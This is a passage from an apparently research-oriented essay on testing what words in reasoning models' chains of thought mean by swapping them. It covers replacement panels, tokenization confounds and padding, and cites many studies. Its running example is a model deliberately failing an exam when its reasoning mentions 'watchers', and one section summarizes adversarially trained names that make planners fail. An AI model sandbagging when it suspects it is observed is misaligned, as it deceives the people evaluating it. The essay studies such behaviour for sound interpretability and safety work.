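They also asked models to guess the gender of someone who had only walked past a place such as a cosmetics store. Places and activities that people associate with women raised the share of "female" answers from 14.2% to 34.8%. Across all the stereotyped concepts, walking past had 73% of the effect of taking part. Eight of the nine models were small, so the effect may be weaker in a large reasoning model. But the irrelevant phrase still shifted answers by about 20 percentage points, more than the effect in the "visitors" example.

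The comparison phrases weren't fully neutral either. Concepts with no gender stereotype still made the smaller models slightly more likely to use female pronouns than generic phrases like "walking down the street" did.

### The sudoku experiment

An informal experiment with o3 had the same problem. A LessWrong user asked o3 to create a cryptic sudoku and included strings of o3's odd vocabulary in the request, such as "marinade disclaim illusions". o3 worked on the puzzle and, as far as its visible reasoning showed, ignored them. The user then replaced them with other words, such as "glitch quantum glitch syntax". This time o3 commented on the phrase and guessed that it was a stylistic choice, and the user reported that the new words influenced the output in obvious ways. The user tentatively suggested that o3's odd words are padding that nudges the model's internal state in some simple direction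 but doesn't carry meaning as ordinary words do.

Another user reran the "glitch" version. o3 mentioned the extra words only once, when aiming for few starting digits to give "a more glitchy feel". This user suggested that o3 took up the glitch theme but ignored the disclaim one because a glitch-themed sudoku is a plausible request and a disclaim-themed one isn't. The supposedly random words "glitch", "syntax", "neural" and "buffer" also all relate to computing, so together they suggest a theme more strongly than unrelated words would.

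The second user then tried words close in meaning to o3's own, such as "renounce sauce renounce visions". o3 wrote in its reasoning that the request mentioned renouncing references, which might mean leaving out sources. Nothing in the request was about references, and the second user couldn't explain the remark. o3 may have read "sauce" as internet slang for "source". If so, a reasonable synonym for "marinade" brought in a meaning that "marinade" doesn't have.

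| Words added to the request | What o3's visible reasoning mentioned | What remains unclear |
|---|---|---|
| o3's odd words | Nothing | Whether they are padding, have a meaning only in o3's own reasoning, or are just no use in a sudoku |
| Computing words | "Glitch", as a style | Whether o3 notices any stray words or only ones that suggest a theme |
| Near-synonyms | Renouncing references | Whether o3 responded to a shared meaning or to a new association |

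The first version is weak evidence for the padding theory, because prompts often contain junk that models usually do best to ignore. The user had also misspelt one of the odd words as "dislaim", so o3 didn't get the exact word it uses. The comparison with "glitch" does show that a replacement can draw attention by suggesting something to do, but it can't show that the original words were meaningless.

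The second user also pointed out that OpenAI shows summaries of o3's reasoning, which may leave out a remark, and that the results seemed to rest on single runs. The rerun had already given a different reaction to the same words. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) describes relying on single responses as a common mistake in studies of prompts. A third user tried the first two versions on GPT-5, which did not comment on the stray words in either.

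### Renamed planning puzzles

Planning puzzles allow a cleaner measurement because a researcher can rename everything in them without changing the solution. In Blocksworld, a model rearranges stacks of blocks using four actions: pick up, put down, stack and unstack. In the "Mystery" version, the actions and the facts about the blocks get unrelated names ("pick up" might become "attack"), and the prompt states the rules using those names.

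Kharlapenko, Stolfo and colleagues (2026), in *Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models*, gave QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model, four-block puzzles under 20 sets of new names. It solved 96% with the ordinary names. Its accuracy with some of the others was:

| Names for pick up, put down, stack, unstack | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| tltezi, jchntg, deesdu, xavirm | 0.65 |
| whisper, banish, entangle, unmask | 0.48 |
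| attack, succumb, overcome, feast | 0.33 |
| flixate, grample, chonder, sprill | 0.29 |
| chop, serve, season, taste | 0.27 |
| prosecute, acquit, testify, appeal | 0.14 |
| release, grasp, separate, combine | 0.07 |
| plant, harvest, nurture, prune | 0.05 |

All of these names are equally arbitrary under the rules. Yet a researcher who used the gardening words would conclude that ordinary names raise accuracy by 91 points, while one who used "whisper" and "banish" would put the gain at 48.

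Kharlapenko and colleagues propose that names from one coherent subject have usual meanings that are harder for the model to override. This fits the results for the gardening and legal names. It also fits those for "release" and "grasp", which stand for picking up and putting down respectively, nearly the reverse of their usual meanings. The cooking names fit less well, since they are just as coherent but the model did about as well with them as with nonsense names. Some support comes from the finding that adding random noise to the model's early representations of the names improved accuracy, perhaps because the noise weakened the misleading associations.

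Even random strings, like those at the top of the table, can bring associations that a neutral replacement should not have. When the actions were renamed with these strings, QwQ identified the puzzle as Blocksworld and translated them back into the usual actions. It used about 2,000 tokens of reasoning, compared with 15,000 to 20,000 for the other names. Kharlapenko and colleagues suspect that a similar version of the puzzle was in QwQ's training data.

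Partial renaming gives a better idea of what one word can do. In *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026) replaced a growing share of the names in 40 Blocksworld puzzles with meaningless strings. Qwen 2.5-72B solved 67.5% of the puzzles with no names replaced, 62.5% with a quarter replaced, 47.5% with half and 40% with all of them. With a quarter replaced, it solved only two fewer puzzles than with none, which could easily be chance, so a test that changes a single name may need far more than 40 puzzles.

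Debnath and colleagues attribute the whole decline to the loss of interpretable names. That goes slightly too far, because the strings were also unfamiliar, which could have caused some of the decline by itself. They may also have taken more tokens, though *LLMs Lean on Priors, Not Programming Language Semantics* (2025) found in a related task that one-token symbols did no better than longer ones.

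### Three kinds of neutral replacement

Different kinds of neutral replacement words give different results, so avoiding loaded words is not enough. Świechowski, Żychowski and Mańdziuk (2026, *Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models. Lessons Learned from General Game Playing*) gave models the formal rules of 35 games and asked for the position after five moves. They replaced the names in the rules with random strings, numbered placeholders like "term1", or everyday nouns like "chair" and "forest". The table shows the share of positions each model got exactly right.

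| Model | Original names | Random strings | Placeholders | Everyday nouns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.734 | 0.643 | 0.583 | 0.523 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.591 | 0.411 | 0.427 | 0.313 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 0.389 | 0.079 | 0.083 | 0.014 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.133 | 0.059 | 0.010 | 0.001 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro lost 9, 15 or 21 points when the original names were replaced, depending on the replacement. All four models did worst with everyday nouns, and Świechowski and colleagues attribute this to the nouns' real meanings conflicting with the rules. They suggest that placeholders cause a different problem, because names like "term14" and "term41" are easy to mix up.

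The direction of the effect can also depend on the scoring method. On a more lenient measure that gives credit for partly correct positions, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored higher with random strings (0.898) than with the original names (0.865).

A replacement that is harmless for one model may lower another's score. In *Adversarially Attacking Symbolic Vocabulary Vulnerabilities In LLM Planners*, Obadinma and Zhu (2026) compared random English words with names generated by a small model that they had told to be deceptive. On Blocksworld, DeepSeek-R1's score fell from 0.89 to about 0.55 with either kind of replacement. OpenAI's o4-mini fell from 0.92 to 0.44 with the random words, but only to 0.72 with the deceptive names.

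Obadinma and Zhu then used reinforcement learning to train the small model to find names that make planners fail. In a simple task of fetching a key and unlocking a door, R1 succeeded 83% of the time with the original names, 73% with random words and 14% with the trained model's choices. When asked to work out what these names stood for in another simple task, R1 mostly could, and it planned well using its own translations. A replacement can therefore hurt a model's performance even when the model can work out what it stands for. So the mask-and-guess control, which checks whether context supplies the meaning, doesn't protect against a badly chosen replacement.

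### How the evidence has changed

An older study shows how easy it is to read too much into a replacement. In *Reasoning or Simply Next Token Prediction?*, Wang, Kantor and colleagues (2024) rewrote questions from MMLU, a broad knowledge test, replacing key terms with dummy words and defining them. "Enzyme assay", for instance, became "Hat", defined as a technique for measuring enzyme activity. GPT-3.5 scored 67.7% on the original test, 61.6% with altered questions, 52.0% with altered answers and 45.9% with both.

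Wang and colleagues took this as a sign of poor comprehension, which may be partly right. But the model had to ignore the usual associations of "Hat" as well as work without the term "enzyme assay", and the study has no condition that separates the two effects. Some of the dummy words were strange choices, such as "Luck" for "false". A definition can also lose information. ChatGPT-4, for example, took the dummy word for Tay-Sachs disease to mean Huntington's, another genetic disorder.

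Newer models do much better with arbitrary names. In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) tested models on 360 hard planning tasks in eight domains and replaced every name with a random string. DeepSeek-R1 solved 41% fewer tasks than with the original names, GPT-5 26% fewer and Gemini 3.1 Pro only 6% fewer. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025) reports that Gemini-3-flash averaged 97% on the smaller puzzles in the PlanBench benchmark, which include a version of Mystery Blocksworld.

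The choice of replacement may soon stop affecting accuracy on well-defined puzzles, but Gemini 3.1 Pro used substantially more reasoning tokens when the names were random. A researcher who recorded only accuracy would have missed most of the effect, so the length of the reasoning is worth recording too. An irrelevant association is also easier to ignore when there is a correct answer to check against. A model deciding whether to fail an exam has no such check, so for decisions like that, the experiments on leakage are probably a better guide than the puzzles.

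Replacing every name doesn't always stop a strong model from recognising the domain. Corrêa and colleagues found that Gemini 3.1 Pro regularly identified four of the eight domains from their structure alone. On the four it didn't recognise, it still did nearly as well as it had before the names were replaced, so memory can't explain most of its success.

### Are nonsense words neutral?

Nonsense words avoid the trouble with "Hat", since people have no existing opinions about a "grample". But people also get meaning from the form of an invented word. English words beginning with "gl", such as "glitter" and "glow", often have to do with shining, so an invented word that starts the same way may also suggest shining.

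Models seem to do this less. In one experiment in *Pseudowords as probes*, Italian speakers saw a real word and chose which of two invented words was closer to it in meaning. A simple program that builds meanings out of letter sequences matched 66% of individual choices, while five language models matched between 49% and 59%. Guessing would match 50%. Only Minerva, a small model trained largely on Italian, did reliably better than chance, and only with one of two prompts.

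This is encouraging for using nonsense words, but the evidence is limited. The experiment covered 50 items in one language, and the newest models in it were o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1. Low agreement with people also doesn't rule out associations, because a model may have different ones. These could come from how the tokenizer splits a word. GPT-4o's tokenizer splits the invented word "mesetta" into "mes" and "etta", and "etta" is an Italian ending that means "little".

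The difference between nonsense and language is also a matter of degree. In *Signal in Noise*, Chu, Desikan and colleagues (2022) found a scale from 0 to 1 in how CharacterBERT, an older model that reads letters instead of tokens, represents strings. Random strings had a median of 0.17, pronounceable invented words 0.50 and real words 0.75. Random strings ending in "s" were closer to real words than most other random strings, perhaps because they resemble plurals.

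Researchers can screen out the most suggestive invented words. *Do Language Models Associate Sound with Meaning?* (2025) built 2,930 invented words, scored them using people's ratings of speech sounds, and treated those near the midpoint as neutral. But people's ratings may be the wrong standard for a swap test if models don't share their associations. It would be better to put each candidate in an unrelated sentence, ask the model being tested what the word suggests, and drop any word that gets consistent answers.

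Even a meaningless word would stand out. If a model writes that it should "look plausible to gramples", the odd word may affect what the model does next. Nonsense words are useful as one more kind of replacement, but they can't provide p(neither).

### A panel of replacements

Since no single replacement is neutral, it is best to use many and see how much the result depends on the choice. The researcher first lists the eligible words. For "watchers", these might be plural nouns for people that are about as common and pleasant as "watchers" and don't share a topic. If the researcher has enough of the model's own reasoning to count words in, frequency there is a better guide than frequency in English. The researcher then randomly draws one set of eligible words that fit the suspected meaning and another set that don't, to avoid favouring words that seem likely to give the expected answer.

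Software can suggest candidate replacements. To make definitions wrong but not absurd, *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology* (2026) used nouns whose similarity to the original word was between 0.55 and 0.70 in GloVe, a numerical representation of word meanings. It then checked that each noun fit the words around it. For a coined word, this method gives only a first list, because GloVe covers only ordinary senses.

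A replacement chosen to be as far as possible from the original word, so that none of the original meaning remains, is likely to bring in a subject of its own. Obadinma and Zhu rewarded their name-finding model for this distance, as one way to make its names more harmful.

*Sleight of Word Benchmark* (2026) tests whether models notice tampering with their output. It uses a panel of 100 words so that no result depends on a single word, and it separately tests "Mandela effect", a phrase that hints at false memories. Swap tests should also test loaded words separately, because a word like "spies" may be interesting in itself but would distort a panel's average.

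The statistical argument for panels is older than language models. *Can We Count on LLMs?* (2024) retells an example that the psychologist Herbert Clark used in 1973. Two experimenters test people on different sets of nouns and verbs. One finds that the nouns score significantly higher, and the other finds that the verbs do. Both results may be right about the words tested, but neither supports a claim about nouns and verbs in general. The experimenters treated a sample of words as if it included every word of interest, a mistake Clark called the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy.

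Suppose the true effect of a swap varies between eligible replacements with a standard deviation of σ. If a researcher uses k replacements and runs n continuations with each, the standard error of the average effect is

√(σ²/k + s²/(kn))

where s is the standard deviation of a single outcome, at most 50 points for a yes-or-no outcome. This leaves out the error in the rate for the original passage, which the researcher can reduce separately. More continuations shrink only the second term. With a σ of 8 points and one replacement, the error can't go below 8 however many times the model runs. With 16 replacements the limit is 8/√16, or 2.

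The benefit is large even if the total number of continuations stays at 1,600:

| Replacements | Continuations with each | Standard error (points) | Lowest possible with unlimited continuations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,600 | 8.1 | 8 |
| 4 | 400 | 4.2 | 4 |
| 16 | 100 | 2.4 | 2 |
| 64 | 25 | 1.6 | 1 |

σ could be higher than 8. Across the 19 sets of names that Kharlapenko and colleagues tested, excluding the random strings, QwQ's accuracy has a standard deviation of about 12 points, little of it due to chance. With a σ of 12, one replacement leaves an error of at least 12 points, and sixteen leave an error of 3. Those sets renamed a whole puzzle, so the spread for a single word may well be smaller. The researcher can estimate that spread from the panel, but not from a single replacement.

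The passages in a swap test are a sample, as are the replacement words. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) recommends using statistical models that treat test items as random, and comparing conditions item by item when the same items appear in each. In a swap test, this means using the same panel of replacement words in every passage where they fit, and modeling variation between passages as well as between words.

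### Swapping in both directions

A panel averages out the peculiarities of individual replacement words, but it can't remove an effect they all share. The model didn't choose any of them. If that alone lowers the rate of deliberate failure by 5 points, the average over 16 words will also be 5 points too low.

Swapping in both directions helps with this. The researcher finds passages where the model wrote "watchers" and changes it to "graders", then finds similar passages where the model wrote "graders" and changes it to "watchers". Let d be how much more "watchers" raises the failure rate than "graders" does, and let e be the effect of making any edit at all:

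watchers → graders: change = −d + e

graders → watchers: change = d + e

The value of d is half the difference between the second change and the first, and e is half their sum. If both swaps lower the rate by 5 points, then d is 0 and e is −5. In that case the two words are interchangeable and the edit caused the whole change. A researcher who had run only the first swap might have decided that "watchers" meant something else. If the first swap lowers the rate by 15 points and the second raises it by 5, then d is 10 and e is −5.

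The calculation assumes that the two sets of passages are alike and that editing has the same effect in both. This is reasonable for "graders", which a model might use in much the same situations. It is much less reasonable for "visitors", because a model that writes about visitors during an exam is probably reasoning about something else. For a word like "illusions", there may be no other word that o3 uses in the same places, in which case the researcher will have only the forward swap and the panel.

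## Matching the tokens: how the swapped words are split and counted

Swapping in both directions cancels any effect that every edit shares, but it can't cancel an effect of token count. Suppose "watchers" is one token and "graders" is two. Changing "watchers" to "graders" adds a token, and changing "graders" to "watchers" removes one. If the extra token alters the model's behaviour, its effect reverses when the swap does, so it becomes part of d, the estimated difference between the two words. The researcher then attributes to meaning an effect of the tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens.

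### How a tokenizer splits words

*Broken Tokens?* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes byte-pair encoding, the method most current models use. The tokenizer starts with single bytes, which for English text means single characters. It finds the pair of neighbouring tokens that occurs most often in a large body of text, merges them into a new token, and repeats this until the vocabulary is full. To encode new text, it splits the text into bytes and applies the same merges in the order it learned them. A given word in a given form therefore always gets the same tokens, but where it is split depends on frequency, not meaning.

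Words with similar spellings can go through different merges and share no tokens. In GPT-2, "dictionary" is one token, while "dictionaries" is "diction" plus "aries". In GPT-4o, according to *Pseudowords as probes*, "glass" is one token, "glitter" is "gl" plus "itter", and "glisten" is "g" plus "listen".

How words are split into tokens matters for the suggestion, by the user who ran the sudoku experiment, that o3's odd words are padding. Another commenter objected that o3 also uses "overshadows" in roughly its normal sense, as when it reasons that a developer's rule "overshadows user instruction". The user replied that " overshadow", with its leading space, is a single token, while " overshadows" is three other tokens: " overs", "had" and "ows". A model stores a separate list of numbers for each token, so training could give " overshadow" a strange use without doing the same to " overshadows".

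The objector answered that "overrides" would have been the more natural word, so o3's choice of "overshadows" suggests a connection between "overshadow" and "overshadows". That seems plausible. Zheng and colleagues mention a proposal that pairs like "dictionary" and "dictionaries" push models to learn how their tokens are spelled, because the tokens alone don't show how the words are related. But a model may still use connected forms differently, so a researcher should test "overshadow" and "overshadows" separately and pool the results only if they agree.

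### Spaces, capitals and rare tokens

In most vocabularies, the space before a word is part of the word's first token. So "watchers" in the middle of a sentence and "watchers" straight after a quotation mark are different strings to the tokenizer, and "Watchers" with a capital is a third. A researcher has to count a replacement's tokens in the place where it will appear, because a count from a word list may be wrong.

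Spaces also matter where the edited text ends and the model's continuation begins. Zheng and colleagues cite several papers reporting that when a prompt ends partway through a token, the model gives the rest of that token an unexpectedly low probability. A stray space after the replacement can cause this, because the model normally writes the space as part of the next word. It is safest to end the edited text right after a complete word and to keep the model's original tokens for everything the edit doesn't touch.

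Leading spaces distort measurements of how likely a word is, too. Oh and Schuler (2024), in *Leading Whitespaces of Language Models' Subword Vocabulary Pose a Confound*, compare "I was a matron in France" with "I was a mat in France". GPT-2 splits "matron" into " mat" and "ron", so "matron" can never get a higher probability than " mat", even though it is the more plausible word here. Part of the improbability of "mat" is instead counted against the next word, " in", because "ron" is much likelier to follow " mat". These probabilities are therefore a poor basis for choosing equally likely replacement words. Oh and Schuler correct the problem by counting the space after a word as part of that word, which requires no retraining.

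Rare tokens cause a different problem, because a string can have its own token even if that token rarely appears in the model's training data. *Inside the LLM Word Factory* (Busigin and Pinter, 2026) cites earlier work linking such under-trained tokens to anomalous outputs. Using one as a replacement could make an inert word look meaningful. A simple check is to ask the model to repeat each candidate and use it in a sentence, and to drop any candidate for which it fails either task.

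### What changes when one token becomes three

If a researcher replaces a one-token word with a three-token word, every later token moves two places along. Most current models represent position by the distances between tokens. The swap doesn't change the distances between the later tokens, but it puts them two places further from the instructions. In a chain thousands of tokens long, this probably matters little.

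The model also gets two more positions to compute in. In *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, Greenblatt (2025) had models answer maths problems without written reasoning, but put filler such as "1 2 3 …" before the answer. On arithmetic problems, Claude Opus 4.5's score rose from 46.8% to 56.5% when the filler counted to 30. GPT-4.1 did not improve, and Gemini 3 Pro's score fell from 53.2% to 31.8% when the filler counted to 100.

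Replacing a one-token word with a three-token word once adds only two positions, far fewer than thirty, and a model in the middle of a long chain of thought already has plenty of room to compute. But replacing every mention of the word, which helps with redundant context, multiplies the difference. If the word appears 15 times, the swap adds 30 positions.

The extra positions can hold intermediate results. *Reading Between the Dots* (2026) decoded the internal states of DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2 at filler positions and recovered intermediate values with 82–94% accuracy. Moving those states from one example to another changed the answer accordingly. Greenblatt had found no measurable benefit from filler for DeepSeek V3 on arithmetic. The tasks differed, but an unchanged score doesn't prove that a model leaves the extra positions unused.

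The probability of the word also changes, because it is now the product of the token probabilities. If each of the three tokens has a probability of 0.5, the word has a probability of 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.125. The later tokens are often almost certain once the model has written the first, so the product may be close to the first token's probability. Averaging the token probabilities would be a mistake, because it would give 0.5 in this example and make the three-token word look as likely as a one-token word with a probability of 0.5.

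*Causal Estimation of Tokenisation Bias* (Lesci, Meister and colleagues, 2025) measures how much a word's probability depends on having its own token. Words with their own tokens are usually more frequent, so simply comparing them with other words would mislead. The paper instead compares the last entries added to a tokenizer's vocabulary with the first ones left out. These are much alike, because the tokenizer adds entries in order and stops at an arbitrary vocabulary size. In models with 850 million parameters, having its own token made a string about 2.7 times as likely on average. In smaller models the factor reached 17.

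This matters when a researcher uses probability to choose replacements or to judge how odd an edit is, and it could help explain why a model writes one form of a word more often than another. It doesn't directly affect what a model does after reading a replacement, because the researcher has already put the word in the text.

### Putting a word back together

The model also has to assemble the word's meaning from its pieces. In *From Tokens to Words*, Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024) studied how several models, including Llama 2 7B, do this. In the early layers, the model gathers information from the earlier pieces of a word at the position of the last piece. Other parts of the network then supply a representation of the whole word at that position.

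To test whether a language model can recover a whole word from its pieces, researchers took words that have their own token and split them artificially, so that "cats" became "ca" plus "ts". In Llama 2, the internal state at the last piece matched the original word in at least one layer for 93.2% of the words. When the researchers instead added a typo, which also breaks a word into unfamiliar pieces, the figure was 66%. For words that naturally take several tokens, they used a different method. They gave the model only the internal state at the word's last piece and asked it to repeat the word. The model never succeeded for 22.6% of these words.

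*Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs* (Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues, 2024) reports a related sign that models assemble tokens into words. At a word's last token, information about the separate tokens fades in the early layers, as if the whole word had replaced them. The same happens with names like "Neil Young", which is another reason to treat a fixed phrase as a possible unit.

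In *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) give evidence that models rely on this process. They fed models text one character at a time and found that the models rebuilt the usual tokens internally. When the researchers blocked information from passing between the characters of a word in the early layers, the models recovered fewer words and did worse on the tasks.

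A model doesn't always combine the pieces of a split word correctly, and where the split falls can make a large difference. Busigin and Pinter split the word "advanced" in two ways for Llama 2 7B. After "ad" plus "vanced", the model predicted continuations like "technology", much as it did after the whole word. After "advance" plus "d", it predicted "raft" and "iet", apparently because it treated the "d" as the start of a new word. They then scored thousands of split words by how closely the model's late internal state matched its state for the whole word. The model's top prediction for the next token was the same as for the whole word 78% of the time in the fifth of cases with the closest match, and 24% of the time in the fifth with the poorest match.

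Words split into more pieces take a few more layers to assemble. Two-piece words were mostly complete by layer 2 of 32 and six-piece words by layer 6, which normally leaves plenty of layers to use the word. A bigger concern than this delay is that the model may fail to assemble the word at all.

### First names, an early example

Researchers found this confound years ago when they swapped people's names. In American data, white and male names are more likely than others to have their own token. If a model treats "Nancy" and "Nichelle" differently, the reason may therefore be how the names are split, as well as the groups of people it associates them with.

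In *Nichelle and Nancy*, An and Rudinger (2023) tried to separate the two explanations. They sorted 686 first names by race or ethnicity, gender and number of tokens, and put them into multiple-choice questions about social situations in which the name shouldn't affect the answer. For each name, they recorded which words in a wrong answer tended to make the model choose it. With "Nichelle", the model chose wrong answers containing "violent" 183 times out of 5,457.

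They then tried to guess which group a name belonged to from these patterns of error. If a model treated two groups alike, the guesses would be right about half the time. For BERT, an older model, the guesses were right almost every time for most pairs of groups. This held for groups that differed in race but matched in gender and token count, and for groups that differed only in token count. The results for RoBERTa and GPT-2 were similar but weaker.

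So both explanations were partly right, though the effect of token count is less certain. Names with fewer tokens also tend to be more frequent, and sorting by race, gender and token count doesn't separate the effect of token count from that of frequency. A name's token count can also differ between models. "Nancy" is one token in BERT and two, "N" and "ancy", in GPT-2 (possibly because no space came before it), so words matched on token count for one model may not be matched for another.

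### Models reading non-standard splits

Newer studies avoid the frequency problem by changing the tokens while keeping the text the same. A string can usually be split in many ways, and a researcher can feed the model a split that its tokenizer would never produce. Zheng and colleagues did this with 20 English benchmarks, splitting prompts at random or into single characters. *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages* (Ghosh and Jyothi, 2026) did the same with six tasks in 27 languages. The table shows what share of its normal score each model kept.

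| Study | Model | Random split | Single characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zheng and colleagues, English | Qwen-2.5-7B | 93.4% | 90.8% |
| | Llama-3.1-8B | 87.7% | 79.4% |
| | OLMo-2-7B | 73.1% | 62.0% |
| Ghosh and Jyothi, 27 languages | Gemma-3-12B | 90.1% | 79.1% |
| | Qwen3-8B | 88.6% | 83.9% |
| | Llama-3.1-8B | 76.2% | 59.0% |

These models are surprisingly robust, given that the researchers changed the tokens of the whole prompt. Splitting one word differently in a long passage should usually have a much smaller effect. In English, the stronger models were also more robust, which suggests that the problem may shrink as models improve. *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models* (2026) describes the general pattern as an approximate symmetry, meaning that models still understand unusual splits, but their internal states and outputs change somewhat.

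Ghosh and Jyothi found larger losses in languages that the tokenizer already breaks into many pieces, so a word-substitution test in one of those languages needs more care than a test in English. Splitting text differently can also raise accuracy. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on sums with ten-digit numbers rose from 36.5% to 70.2% when Zheng and colleagues grouped the digits in threes from the right, as people do, instead of from the left.

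A more serious limitation is that the odd splits were in the user's message. Zheng and colleagues found that models trained only to predict text did very badly on character-by-character prompts and produced sentences like "I aam glade tio hear". The models seemed to treat the unusual tokens as misspellings and copy them. Models trained to follow instructions avoided this, apparently because they had learned to reply fluently whatever the user's message looked like. When the researchers trained a small model without the markers that separate the user's message from the reply, the share of common English words in its output fell from 79% to 7%.

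In a word-substitution test on a chain of thought, the edited word is in the model's own text, and no such marker separates it from what the model writes next. The figures in the table may therefore overstate how well a model copes there. But one oddly split word is a much smaller disturbance than a whole message split into single characters, so the size of the effect is hard to guess without measuring it.

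### The same letters in different tokens

The sharpest control for tokenization applies this idea to the tested word itself. The researcher keeps the text identical but feeds the word to the model as different tokens. For example, o3 normally reads " overshadow" as one token. Its vocabulary also contains " overs", "had" and, almost certainly, "ow", so someone with the right access could supply the same word as three tokens. Any change in behaviour would then come from the tokens.

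Adding this version to an ordinary swap divides the result into two parts:

p(replacement) − p(original) = [p(replacement) − p(resplit)] + [p(resplit) − p(original)]

Here p(resplit) is the probability of the outcome when the model reads the original word split into as many tokens as the replacement. Suppose a model fails an exam on purpose 60% of the time with the original word, 56% with the same word split into three tokens, and 45% with a three-token replacement. The swap lowers the rate by 15 points, of which 4 come from the split and 11 from the change of word.

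An effect of 4 percentage points is hard to measure. With 400 continuations of each version, the difference between 60% and 56% has a standard error of about 3.5 points, and reducing it to 1 point would take nearly 4,900 of each. A researcher who finds no change with 400 can rule out a large effect of tokenization, which is often enough, but can't rule out a small one.

The control is itself flawed, because a replacement that naturally takes three tokens appears that way in training, whereas " overshadow" is hardly ever split into " overs", "had" and "ow". When Zheng and colleagues gave Llama models an oddly split word and a real misspelling and asked which was misspelt, the models did little better than chance. The same models could repeat the oddly split words correctly over 90% of the time, so they recognised the words but seemed to treat them as typos.

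The control therefore probably exaggerates the effect of an ordinary difference in token count. If resplitting the word doesn't change the model's behaviour, tokenization is unlikely to explain the result of the swap. If it does, the cause could be the number of tokens or the apparent misspelling.

Using several splits helps, because one bad split like "advance" plus "d" could produce most of the change. Busigin and Pinter also trained a simple detector that predicts from the early layers whether the model will combine the pieces of a split word. Given one successful and one failed split from normal text, it ranked them correctly about 97% of the time in Llama 2 7B. A researcher could use a similar detector to drop failed splits before running the test. Busigin and Pinter studied only words that have their own token, so the detector may not work for words that don't.

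The control can also work in reverse, by merging several tokens into one. Kaplan and colleagues added a model's internal representation of a multi-token word to its vocabulary as a single new token. They did not retrain the model, and it maintained its general performance. This would let a researcher compare a three-token replacement word with a one-token version of it, at least for words whose tokens the model successfully combines.

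Zhao, Land and colleagues (2026), in *Shorthand for Thought*, gave three reasoning models new tokens for common phrases and fine-tuned them to use these tokens throughout their chains of thought, which shortened the chains by 8.1% on average. Of 15 comparisons of accuracy, 3 showed equivalence within two percentage points, 11 were inconclusive and 1 showed a real loss, from 78.1% to 74.8%. But a version of the same model fine-tuned without the new tokens scored 75.2%, so most of that loss seems to come from the fine-tuning. These results are mildly encouraging, though fine-tuning also gave the models a chance to get used to the new tokens.

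For all of these methods, the researcher has to pass the model a list of tokens, because a service that accepts only text will apply the standard tokenizer and undo the split. Outside researchers can do this with open-weight models but not with o3. Adding a hyphen or a typo is a poor substitute, because it changes the spelling as well as the tokens.

### Matching lengths, and the trouble with padding

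Without token-level access, the best option is to choose replacements with the same number of tokens as the tested word. If the panel is large enough, the researcher can also include some words with more tokens and see whether the effect of the swap grows with token count. Frequency could still explain such a trend, as it could with first names, so these words should be about as common as the others.

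Equal token counts don't guarantee a good match. In the sudoku experiment, the user replaced o3's odd words with random single tokens. One of the odd tokens, "—they", became "fx", which left the string "puzzlefx" in the request. The token count matched, but the swap had removed a dash and a pronoun and created a word that doesn't exist.

Which tokens a word is split into can matter too. *Pseudowords as probes* describes earlier findings that models overrate the similarity of items that share a token. One example is the Chinese characters for "camel" and "tailbone", which share their first token but not the component that indicates their meaning. A replacement that shares a token with the tested word may therefore preserve some of that word's effect, making a meaningful word seem to have little or none.

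When no suitable word exists, a researcher could equalise the lengths by padding, for example by adding two meaningless tokens to the original version if the replacement is two tokens longer. But Himelstein, LeVi and colleagues (2025) show in *Silent Tokens, Loud Effects* that even the special tokens meant for padding can change what a model does. Software normally hides these tokens from the model, but the team made them visible and put between 1 and 128 of them in front of prompts for ten models.

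As few as four padding tokens sharply reduced the quality of answers from both Llama 2 models and a small Qwen model, while the Gemma models were hardly affected. Llama-3.1-8B was given a question about a grandfather and a grandson that had no clear answer. With no padding it chose the grandfather, with one or two padding tokens it answered that it couldn't tell, and with four it chose the grandfather again. This is only one example, but one or two tokens is the amount a researcher would add to match a pair of words.

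Ordinary filler isn't neutral either. Greenblatt found that dots and dummy Latin text raised Opus 4.5's maths score about as much as counting did. Padding in the middle of a sentence also makes the text look strange, and hiding the padding from the model removes the extra positions it was meant to supply. With an open model, a researcher worried only about the shift in later positions can leave a gap in the position numbers instead of adding tokens. Otherwise, a different replacement word is usually better than padding.

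## Making the edit: ungrammatical and unlikely text

A replacement can have as many tokens as the original word and still make the sentence absurd ("I should look plausible to Tuesday") or ungrammatical ("I should look plausible to quickly"). Such text is off-distribution, meaning that it is unlike the model's training text and unlike anything the model would write. The model's behaviour on it may be a poor guide to its normal behaviour.

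The error can go either way. The odd word may disrupt the model, so that an inert word looks meaningful. Or the model may discount the odd word as noise and carry on as before, so that a meaningful word looks inert. A rough formula covers both:

measured change = (1 − λ)m + δ

Here m is the change that losing the word's meaning would cause, λ is the share of continuations in which the model ignores the replacement, and δ is the change caused by the disturbance alone. Suppose losing "watchers" would lower the rate of deliberate failure by 15 points, but the model ignores the replacement four times out of five. The measured drop is then only 3 points, which most tests would miss. If "watchers" has no effect but the awkward sentence lowers the rate by 8 points, the researcher attributes that drop to the word.

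In the exam example, a clumsy swap can also raise the failure rate by confusing the model, even if the model isn't failing deliberately. To help tell the two apart, the researcher can record whether the model writes down a plan to fail, and make the same edit in exams that the model has no reason to fail.

### An older argument about masked words

This problem predates reasoning models. Researchers used to delete or mask words and measure how far a text classifier's confidence fell, to find out which words it relied on. Critics asked whether the confidence fell because information was missing or because the input was strange.

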